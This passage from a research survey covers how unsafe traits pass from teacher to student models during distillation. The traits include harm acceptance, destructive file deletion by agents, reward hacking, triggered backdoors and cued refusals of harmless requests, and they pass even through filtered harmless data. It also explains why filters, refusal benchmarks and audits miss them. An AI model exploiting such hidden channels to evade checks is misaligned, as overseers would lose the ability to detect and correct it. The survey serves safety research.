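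All the teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once, and they used one correct response from each. The resulting datasets contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Students trained on them became better at held-out questions, as intended, but they also made different decisions on ManagerBench:

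| Teacher | Teacher's harm avoidance | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Untrained | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |

The students of the two opposed teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite. A third student, Ministral-8B, showed the same ordering. The harm-avoiding students were also less willing to pursue their objective in control scenarios where only property was at risk. They had therefore become more cautious in general, not just better at protecting people.

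These students' rates are close to their teachers', but this didn't hold for other pairings. Tang and Yen's second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, avoided harm in 48.0% and 21.2% of scenarios. This 26.8-point gap is almost as large as the first pair's, but the teachers' Granite students hardly differed, and the effect on the other two students was weaker and less consistent. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause.

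The method of distillation also mattered. Askin and others had found that traits can pass through on-policy distillation, so Tang and Yen tried it with the Qwen3-32B teachers and 6,943 knowledge questions. The harm-accepting teacher again produced the less harm-avoidant student. The gaps were statistically significant but much smaller, at 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. For Qwen2.5, almost all of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher and by the untrained one had nearly the same results (35.8% and 35.5%).

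The students showed no consistent difference by teacher on two standard refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but the teachers had hardly differed on these tests either, so there was little to inherit. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.5% for the untrained model. A developer who used only these tests to choose a teacher would have considered the harm-accepting teacher about as safe as the untrained model, although it avoided harm half as often when an objective was at stake.

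### The 2% of tokens where the teachers diverge

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the beginning of each response and compared their most likely next tokens. They call a token a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the response would choose it and the other teacher would choose a different one. Only about 2% of tokens qualified. Most were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. The same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another.

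They then trained new students on the same responses but left those positions out of the loss. As a control, they left out an equal number of randomly chosen positions instead.

| Positions left out | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out divergence tokens removed 29% of the original gap for Qwen2.5 and 59% for Granite, with no significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. For Qwen2.5, nearly all of the change came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student becoming less cautious. The harm-accepting teacher's student avoided harm in 31.0% of scenarios before the tokens were left out and 31.7% after. A developer who used this method to clean up a bad teacher's data would therefore have made that student almost no safer.

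Having another model paraphrase the responses didn't eliminate the difference either, and the paraphrasing model itself shifted the students' harm avoidance. When Ministral-8B did the paraphrasing, for instance, all three Qwen2.5 students ended up less harm-avoidant than before distillation, even the student of the harm-avoiding teacher.

Safety training after distillation helped or hurt depending on the method. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses, raised harm avoidance in every student. But the harm-accepting teacher's students still scored lower than the untrained teacher's students, at 39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5 and 65.5% against 72.5% for Granite. After ordinary fine-tuning on safety data, harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students tested, and they complied with more harmful requests.

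### How much of a weakened refusal gets through

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a disposition in teacher models to see how much of it a student would acquire. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. Earlier research had found a direction in this activity that controls refusal. They subtracted different amounts of it to make teachers that refused less and less often. Each teacher answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a separate copy of the original model on each teacher's answers. They then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

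Their transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{control student's compliance}}{\text{steered teacher's compliance} - \text{unsteered teacher's compliance}}$$

A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means complete transfer. The control student trained on answers from the unsteered teacher.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
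|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Llama-2 students were nearly unaffected until their teacher complied with almost everything. Qwen2.5 students acquired part of their teacher's change much earlier, and the fraction they acquired grew as the teacher changed more. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 has the more robust safety training, but they didn't test this. They also didn't run a control with random steering directions, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher's activity weakens refusal in its students.

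Results like these don't fit the question of whether a student copies its teacher's typical behavior or its rare failures. The students trained on answers to harmless prompts, so the data contained neither typical nor rare responses to harmful ones. König and colleagues also had the teacher always choose its most likely next token, which rules out rare compliance, but the student still acquired a general willingness to comply.

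The student's compliance rate can't be inferred directly from the teacher's either. At a steering strength of 0.15, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 59% of harmful requests, while its student complied with 25%. Someone who looked only at the training data would have predicted no change in the student.

The evidence is much weaker for a teacher that rarely fails, like the one in the running example. The mildest steering brought the Qwen2.5 teacher to 5%, and its student complied with 7 of 100 requests, against 6 for the control student. That difference could easily be chance. A teacher with only occasional lapses may have too weak a disposition to pass on, or the effect may be too small for a test of this size to detect. But a low failure rate doesn't guarantee a weak disposition, because the test may miss a strong one, as the refusal tests did with the harm-accepting teacher.

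### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the effect in agents, which act through software tools. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a file containing malicious code. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. A filter removed any plan that named a destructive tool or contained one of 25 word patterns, including "delete" and "scrub".

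Students trained on the remaining plans faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as "dealing with a suspicious file", where they could either delete something or take a reversible action like archiving. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, which had rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A developer who had trained only the second student might have concluded that the filter nearly worked.

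Some of the increase came from the teacher's habit of writing short plans that committed to one action immediately, which students picked up, rather than from its preference for deletion. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. Its students chose destructive actions in 6.9% of trials. The researchers then let the agents investigate first and actually execute their actions. In this setting, the deletion-trained teacher's student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model. The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, but training had changed what they did by default when the instructions left a choice.

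A stricter filter didn't help. Dang and colleagues had a language model check 1,200 plans that had passed the first filter, and it removed only one. After retraining, the average destructive rate was 41.8%. They suggest that the first filter may itself have conveyed some of the signal. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the remaining set of tasks might reflect which tasks led the teacher to mention deletion. An auditor who checks one plan at a time can't see that pattern. But selection isn't the whole explanation, because the filter removed few of the larger models' plans and those models still passed on the trait.

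Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students didn't inherit this behavior, but the teacher itself had learned it only weakly. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher that answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. The sequences contained no names or French, yet the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0.0% of those with a male name. A student can therefore inherit the condition that triggers a behavior as well as the behavior itself.

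### Filtering out reward hacking

Developers who distill from a model that sometimes cheats on tasks can delete the episodes in which it cheated, but only if they have a filter that recognizes cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed the common practice of keeping every teacher response that passes the task's own check, and 15,599 of about 16,000 passed. This kind of filter keeps successful hacks because they pass the check too.

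In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter filter. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and a system prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests, sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest solutions. After checking with a language model and by hand, they had 146 examples left. They then trained models on these without the encouraging prompt.

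GPT-4o hacked more after this training than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. All the models still hacked more than they did after training that kept the encouraging prompt. Azarbal notes that the increase can occur even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

This signal was partly visible in the reasoning traces. Half of them mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, although the final solutions were honest. The effect also passed between different base models, so Azarbal and colleagues don't consider it purely subliminal. One commenter suggested that the training taught models to think about hacking as well as to decide against it. That could explain the opposite results, because a model that rarely thinks about hacking would mainly learn to consider it, while one that hacks constantly would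 mainly learn to stop.

So deleting the hacks didn't prevent later hacking in GPT-4o, though it might still prevent broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models became more misaligned after learning to exploit loopholes in 103 coding problems. Its control models were trained on a version without the loopholes. That control doesn't test filtering, because closing a loophole stops a model from learning the hack, while a filter is applied to the outputs of a model that has already learned it. Cloud and colleagues' math reasoning experiment is closer to a test of filtering, although their teacher was trained on insecure code instead of reward hacking. Their student became misaligned even though it was trained only on the teacher's correct and aligned reasoning.

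### What carries the signal

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the evidence suggests that more than one is at work.

Zur and others proposed an early explanation called token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. A model that favors "owl" would then slightly favor particular numbers, and a student trained on those numbers would come to favor "owl". Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that entanglement plays a causal part in the number experiments but isn't the main factor. In a separate setup with noise as input, removing the entanglement stopped the transfer completely. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that a "link" between two tokens can mean several things. For instance, the probabilities of a number and an animal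 might rise and fall together in the outputs without the number affecting the animal.

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much transfer number frequencies alone can produce by replacing every number in the training data with one drawn at random according to the teacher's overall frequencies. In Pythia models, this data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, but in OLMo models it produced only 5–36%. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had also found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on number frequencies in some models and more on the order of the numbers in others.

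Schrodi and others found that the effect persisted without entangled tokens and traced it to divergence tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss largely suppressed transfer through numbers, a stronger result than Tang and Yen got with ordinary answers. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how it changes the student.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also shifts the numbers the teacher writes in ways specific to that model. A student with the same internals can best reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, so it picks up the love of cats too.

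They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activity, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the prompt, the trait transferred. Resetting the student's activity along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect. The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the original model's stated preference, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers.

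A single steering vector can't explain all of the transfer, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, but the best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%.

Liu and colleagues show how a weak signal can build up along such a direction. For each response $r$, they compare its probability with and without the teacher's biased prompt:

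$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Averaged over the biased teacher's outputs, this is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the outputs at all. For single responses, $G$ correlated only weakly with the student's movement along the trait direction, at between 0.05 and 0.27 after one step. Sorting responses into ten groups by $G$ and training a student on each gave a correlation between 0.77 and 0.85 after 200 steps. Penalizing movement along that direction during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. However, a developer would have to know which trait to look for, because the penalty applies only to the chosen direction.

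In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They found that transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences with full training. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training in a small Pythia model, so LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't necessary.

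Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show the trait only in a setting like the one it was trained in. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about preferences. With Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, so a developer who tested it only with the default prompt would have concluded that it had inherited nothing.

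## Experiments that vary the training objective

Most students in the last section learned from text their teachers wrote. If logit or on-policy distillation transferred fewer bad traits, a developer could keep an imperfect teacher and train the student differently. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that training with reverse KL should keep the student close to the teacher's confident behavior and away from poorly supported responses that may be unsafe. Testing such claims requires keeping the teacher fixed and training students from it in several ways.

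### One misaligned teacher, three training methods

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teachers by fine-tuning ordinary chat models on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice. Each student started from the same chat model as its teacher and learned from the teacher on 240 harmless prompts about 29 subjects.

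In the first method, the teacher wrote five answers to each prompt, a judge model removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent, and the student imitated the rest. In the second, logit distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's full probabilities on the same text, using forward KL. The third, on-policy distillation, used reverse KL, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen.

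Four Llama-3.1-8B teachers, fine-tuned on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports, gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on average. The original model did so for 6.7%. The students' rates depended on the training method and on the prompts:

| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 67.2% | 24.5% |
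| Full probabilities, forward KL | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With everyday prompts, every method passed on most of the misalignment. The on-policy result is the most surprising, because those students never trained on text their teacher had written. The order of the last two rows probably means little. On a wider test with twelve kinds of question, on-policy students averaged 41.2%, full-probability students 39.9%, sampled-text students 29.8%, and the teachers 52.1%. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same pattern, with sampled text weakest and the other two methods within a percentage point of each other. All of these students trained with LoRA, which seems to make this kind of transfer easier.

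### Why mode-seeking gave no protection

A simple mode-seeking argument implies that an on-policy student should be much safer. The student starts out well behaved, and the teacher scores only what the student writes. If the student rarely writes a misaligned answer, the teacher has few chances to reinforce one. At worst, training would amplify the few misaligned answers the student does write, so removing them should stop the transfer.

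Askin and colleagues tested that last step by having the judge model check the student's answers before each update and discard any with a low score, which removed 15–20% of them. The Llama students still ended at 39.6% misaligned, compared with 39.3% without the filter. The figures with and without the filter were 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

The prediction relies on mode-seeking, which happens when a student can't match its teacher's full distribution. But these students could come close, because they had the same size and starting weights as their teachers. Besides, the four Llama teachers' typical answers were misaligned, at least on the test questions, so a student that copied only typical behavior would have been more misaligned than one that copied the full distribution.

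The prediction also treats a misaligned answer as a single event that the student either samples or doesn't, even though the teacher scores every token. The teacher's bad fine-tuning had apparently also changed the probabilities it gives to ordinary words in acceptable answers. The student writes these words often, so reverse KL strongly pushes its probabilities for them toward the teacher's. Because the same weights produce all of a model's behavior, many small corrections to acceptable answers can change how the student answers quite different questions. Askin and colleagues likewise conclude that the teacher shifts the student's distribution broadly instead of reinforcing its rare bad answers.

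On-policy distillation probably transfers a teacher's traits best when teacher and student began as the same model. Tang and Yen used student models from other model families, and on-policy distillation passed on less of the teacher's disposition than training on sampled text did. On-policy distillation can also help transfer good traits. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining passed on more resistance to attacks when the student wrote the training text than when the teacher did.

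### The teacher's probabilities or the text?

Students trained on math problems picked up much less misalignment, even though they trained on more than six times as many responses and received about twice as many updates. Askin and colleagues think that misaligned behavior has fewer chances to appear in math solutions. Even so, these students gave misaligned answers about four times as often as the original model.

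Students can pick up the trait from correct solutions the teacher didn't write, provided they are trained to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on those solutions. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 math problems, students that matched the teacher's probabilities on its own solutions reached 28.0%, compared with 21.8% for students that matched its probabilities on the dataset's reference solutions.

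Training on bad answers can also make a model safer if the training target comes from an aligned teacher. Askin and colleagues took Llama models that gave misaligned answers 75.3% of the time and used 800 of the bad answers that had misaligned each model to train it to match an aligned teacher's probabilities for every next token. The misalignment rate fell to 3.3%. Someone who inspected only the data would have predicted the wrong result, because imitating the same text would have taught the models to misbehave.

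Filtering protects a developer less when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities than when it trains on sampled text, because a filter checks only the words in the text.

### Refusals that depend on a cue

Mansurov and colleagues compared two of these methods on the teachers they had trained to refuse harmless requests when a cue was present, one a Qwen model and the other a Gemma model. Each student learned from its teacher on 3,000 ordinary instructions, either by imitating the teacher's text or by matching its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The table shows how often the students refused with the cue that transferred best, to which the teachers responded almost every time:

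| Student | Before distillation | Sampled text | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues tried three other cues. No student trained on sampled text refused more than 5.5% of prompts with any cue, and on average these students refused slightly less often than the original models. Students trained by logit distillation on ordinary instructions refused between 6.5% and 85.5% of prompts. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

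De Muri and others (2025), whom Mansurov and colleagues cite, found that most triggers don't survive training on sampled text, because the text almost never contains them, but that some can survive if ordinary text contains enough of them. Ordinary text does contain enough of the cue in the table, yet the cue still didn't transfer through sampled text here, so such exposure may help without being sufficient. Logit distillation doesn't seem to need this exposure, since the Gemma-4B student still refused 41.5–46.0% of the time with cues that ordinary instructions would hardly ever contain. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that triggered behavior can also pass through on-policy distillation if a small share of the training prompts contains the cue, though the behavior tends to appear later when that share is smaller.

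Logit distillation may transmit the refusals because the teacher gave them a small probability even on prompts without the cue. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence. Without the cue, its average log probability per token was still −0.27 for the Qwen teacher and −0.49 for the Gemma teacher. For a sentence of about 20 tokens, this works out very roughly to one response in 200 for Qwen and one in 20,000 for Gemma. Logit distillation could pick up these small probabilities, while the refusal would seldom appear in a few thousand samples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's students inherited more of the refusals even though their teacher gave the sentence a much lower probability.

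The students also refused in their own words. None reproduced the teacher's sentence exactly, even in the setting with 85.5% refusals, so a developer who searched their outputs for that sentence would have found no matches. Some said they didn't understand the question, some treated a harmless task as sensitive, and some mistook the cue for a typing error.

Students trained on sampled text may have picked up some of the refusal behavior despite their low refusal rates. The tests always used the student's most likely next token, so a student that would have refused in a third of random samples could have scored zero. The average log probability of the teacher's sentence rose after training on sampled text, from −4.95 to −2.22 per token for Qwen3-1.7B and from −3.20 to −1.38 for Gemma-4B. There was no comparable student of a normal teacher, so it isn't clear how much of that rise came from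 the hidden refusals.

Sampled text and logit distillation differed far less in how much knowledge of test questions they passed on. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and included some of those questions in the test. Students that learned from ordinary instructions gained 4.8 points on average under either method. Students that learned from number sequences gained 3.2 points from sampled text and 1.9 from logit distillation.

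These gains are small, however. GPQA training raised the Qwen teacher's score from 24.2% to 56.6%, while its same-size students reached at most 29.8%. The test has only 198 questions, so a three-point gain is about six more correct answers. A control student that learned number sequences from a teacher without GPQA training gained 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the corresponding student of the GPQA-trained teacher. The evidence is better for ordinary instructions, where the control students gained nothing.

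### A habit of writing in Spanish

The on-policy and full-probability students in Askin and colleagues' experiment differed in who wrote the text, the direction of the KL and how many tokens the teacher scored. Piskorz and colleagues varied who wrote the text and the direction of the KL separately. They told a Qwen2.5-3B teacher to reason in Spanish and used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B students on science questions, which the students saw without the instruction. GPT-5 judged the language of 1,000 answers from each student, including answers to medical and math questions from outside the training set.

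| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Spanish | Spanish |
| Student writes the text | Spanish | Mostly English |

Neither reverse KL nor student-written text was enough by itself to keep the student writing in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when the student has begun an answer in English, the teacher still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability despite its instruction. With reverse KL, the student can therefore keep its loss low by continuing in English, and training barely corrects the very low probabilities it gives to Spanish words. Forward KL raises those probabilities wherever the teacher prefers the Spanish words.

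Teacher-written text changes this because the student then trains in the middle of Spanish sentences, where it also predicts a Spanish word next. At the start of training, the loss compares both reverse-KL students with the teacher in the same way on the first token of an answer. The difference between them must therefore come from what they learn on later tokens, which then changes how they begin their answers.

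Piskorz and colleagues ran each combination only once at each of two learning rates. The teacher was also following an instruction, and a teacher trained to write in Spanish might be less likely to continue in English.

A second result fits the idea that forward KL preserves more of what a teacher does. In an experiment with three runs per setting, students that trained on their own text solved about as many number puzzles on the first try under either KL, but the forward-KL students solved clearly more when given ten tries. Having more varied answers helps with puzzles, but that variety could also preserve a rare failure.

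### Which explanation fits all three experiments?

A trait's breadth doesn't seem to fully explain whether it transfers. The first two experiments fit the idea that broad traits transfer and narrow ones don't, since misalignment and knowledge of a subject affect many of a teacher's outputs, while a refusal that needs a cue affects few. But a habit of writing in Spanish affects nearly every word, and on-policy reverse KL still didn't pass it on.

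Another possible explanation is that a trait transfers when it is visible in the training text, though one result doesn't fit. Spanish was visible in the teacher-written text, and it transferred. The triggered refusals did not transfer, and they seldom if ever appeared in sampled answers to ordinary instructions. But students trained on Askin and colleagues' text still gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, even though the judge model had removed the visible misalignment from it.

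In on-policy training, transfer may depend on whether the student's own samples include the behavior. For example, a student that always writes in English never produces a Spanish sentence. But the filtered on-policy students became misaligned even though the judge had removed their visibly bad answers.

All the results fit a more specific condition. For a student to pick up a trait, the training text must include places where the trait changes the teacher's next-token probabilities, and the loss must respond to those changes. A misaligned teacher's probabilities seem to differ in many places even in harmless answers, so every method picks up the trait. When a hidden cue triggers the teacher's trait, ordinary prompts change its probabilities only slightly, mostly for improbable tokens, and sampling loses those changes. The Spanish-writing teacher differs greatly from its student, but while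 the student writes English, the difference is largely in words the student almost never chooses, and reverse KL responds only weakly to those.

This explanation was easy to fit to known results. A real test would be to measure how much a trait changes the teacher's probabilities on the training text and use that to predict, before training, which students will inherit the trait.

### Teachers that err at random

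None of these teachers resembles the one in the running example. Askin and colleagues' Llama teachers misbehaved in most of their test answers, Piskorz and colleagues' teacher wrote Spanish because it was instructed to, and Mansurov and colleagues' teachers refused almost every time the cue appeared. A random lapse, occurring once in a thousand samples of the same prompt, might transfer quite differently. No published experiment seems to have tested this with unsafe behavior.

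The closest experiment, in *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used formatting errors. The models had to score eight items and list the scores. The researchers trained the teachers to end the list one item early at random, usually in about 20% of samples. The students almost never made this mistake before distillation.

Students trained on sampled text erred about as often as their teachers. The researchers tested six pairs of models, and also tested two of the pairs for a second error, repeating an item in the list. Across these eight comparisons, the teachers erred in 18.8–22.0% of samples and the students in 18.5–23.2%. This is direct evidence that students can inherit a teacher's failure rate as well as its typical behavior, though these errors were far more common than one in a thousand.

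On-policy students behaved very differently depending on the KL. Li and colleagues varied the teacher's error rate for one Qwen3 pair and measured the student's rate after 42 training steps:

| Teacher's error rate | Student's rate, forward KL | Student's rate, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 8.0% | 4.1% | under 0.05% |
| 19.4% | 13.4% | under 0.05% |
| 48.3% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 77.9% | 62.8% | 0% |

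The last row is hard to reconcile with the usual description of reverse KL. That teacher made the error in most of its samples, so a student that copied its typical behavior should have made it too. The student's own tendency not to make the error kept it out, regardless of how often the teacher made it.

Reverse KL's gradient barely corrects a choice that the student almost never makes, which explains the direction of this result. If the teacher makes the error 20% of the time at the point where the list could end, and the student makes it 0.07% of the time, forward KL initially pushes the student toward the error about 50 times as strongly as reverse KL does. To test whether this difference mattered, Li and colleagues scaled up reverse KL's correction at that one decision to match the size of forward KL's, without changing its direction. The students then learned the error in every run,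 for both pairs of models tested. However, the gradients at that decision predicted the speed of learning poorly, because updates elsewhere in the text also affect the decision.

### Reverse KL as a delay

Students trained with reverse KL could still acquire the error if training ran longer. When Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students for 210 steps instead of 42, three ended with error rates of 17–20%, close to the teacher's. The other five stayed near zero. A developer who trained only one student could therefore have seen either nearly the teacher's error rate or almost no errors.

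A student that already makes the error occasionally has much less protection. Qwen3 students that made it in at least 0.11% of samples before distillation reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, while students that started at 0.05% or below did not. For another model, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. This matters for safety because small models often aren't reliable to begin with. Even the control students in König and colleagues' steering experiments complied with 2% and 6% of harmful requests. If the same threshold applied to compliance, reverse KL would give such students little protection against a worse teacher.

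The same dependence on the student's samples can help when the teacher is the safer model. If the student makes a mistake often, its samples contain many instances for reverse KL to correct. Li and colleagues built a student that frequently ran past the end of the list, and training with reverse KL eliminated this error.

But when the student learned from the faulty teacher to stop at the end of a list, it also began stopping one item too soon, in 9.0% of samples on average. It had never done this before. A teacher without the error corrected the overrun just as well and did not cause early stopping. Learning a teacher's common decision can therefore also teach the student a rare one. Li and colleagues think misalignment could have passed through Askin and colleagues' on-policy training in the same way.

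Some developers exaggerate the difference between the teacher and the original student during training, hoping the student will surpass the teacher. Except in one run, this had little effect on an error that training with reverse KL had not transmitted. However, it greatly amplified an error the student already made. One student's error rate rose by 48 percentage points from 1.3%, although its teacher erred in only 19.4% of samples.

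### Copying a decision without copying what follows

Students can also inherit a teacher's tendency to keep writing when it should stop, but write something different from what the teacher wrote. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a teacher to add a fixed sentence after some of its database queries. The teacher did so in 14.4% of samples where the error was possible. After on-policy training with forward KL, the students added text in 25.2% of such samples. None of it contained the teacher's sentence, and it was mostly a second query.

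A safety failure could transfer the same way. Training with forward KL might make a student open with "Sure" more often than its teacher does, and the student would then have to continue without having learned what the teacher would write. That continuation might be more or less harmful than the teacher's rare compliant responses, or it might be incoherent.

The lowest teacher rate in the experiments with errors, 2.25%, is still more than 20 times the rate of full compliance in the running example. By the same gradients, a teacher that fails in 0.1% of samples would push a forward-KL student toward failure about 200 times more weakly than one that fails in 20%. It is also uncertain whether a refusal depends on one early token, as the end of a list does. In Li and colleagues' much longer training run on math problems, the student adopted teacher phrases that it had never produced before, which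 suggests that the delay may not hold for natural behavior. A direct test would need a teacher that complies at random with dangerous requests about 0.1% of the time, several students trained with each objective, and enough random samples from each student to measure a rate that low.

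## What students inherit from teachers that refuse

Researchers deliberately gave a flaw to most of the teachers in the last two sections. Developers more often have a teacher that reliably refuses dangerous requests and want a student that does the same. In experiments with such teachers, some students failed far more often than their teachers and others failed less often.

### What a student can learn from a refusal

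The simplest thing a student could learn from a teacher's refusals of dangerous requests is to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". It could also learn which requests to refuse and which to answer. Or it could learn a reason for refusing, for instance that an answer would help someone build a weapon, and apply it to requests that look nothing like the training data.

If every training prompt is an openly dangerous request, the data can't distinguish these possibilities. Three students could all match the teacher perfectly in training and then behave differently:

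| Request | Student that learned a phrase | Student that learned to react to certain words | Student that learned the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same request, reworded to avoid "bomb" | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| How to make a bath bomb | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| How to bake bread | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

Adding ordinary questions with ordinary answers would correct the first student. The second would need training cases near the boundary, like those in the two middle rows.

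Even then, most of the training loss comes from wording. Suppose half the prompts are dangerous and a refusal is 50 tokens long. A student that can't tell the prompts apart, and so begins a refusal half the time, has an extra loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats per response. If it also gives each token of the teacher's stock refusal a probability of only one third, that adds $50 \times \log 3 = 55$ nats per refusal. Learning the wording therefore reduces the loss on a refusal about 80 times as much as learning which prompts to refuse.

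Refusal phrases also come before reasons in the text. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) pushed a model toward refusing and looked for the tokens that became more probable. At the first position, these were words like "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Over the first seven positions, words like "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" became prominent.

### Copying o1-mini's refusals

Models often refuse a dangerous request in English but comply when it is in a language with less training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this by copying refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected its responses to 28,190 prompts in ten languages from a safety dataset called XSafety and fine-tuned three open models on them. They then tested the models on MultiJail, which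 has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of them absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe one:

| Model | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

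Training on all the responses made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and repeated training runs confirmed this. Llama's small increase in unsafe answers could be due to chance, although it also gave fewer safe answers and more nonsensical ones.

After distillation, Gemma failed more often than its teacher, o1-mini, and more often than it had before. Its failure rate would have been close to zero if it had copied only o1-mini's typical behavior, and about 3% if it had also copied o1-mini's rate of failure. Gemma failed on about 680 of the 3,150 prompts and o1-mini on about 98, so at least 85% of Gemma's failures were on prompts where o1-mini did not fail.

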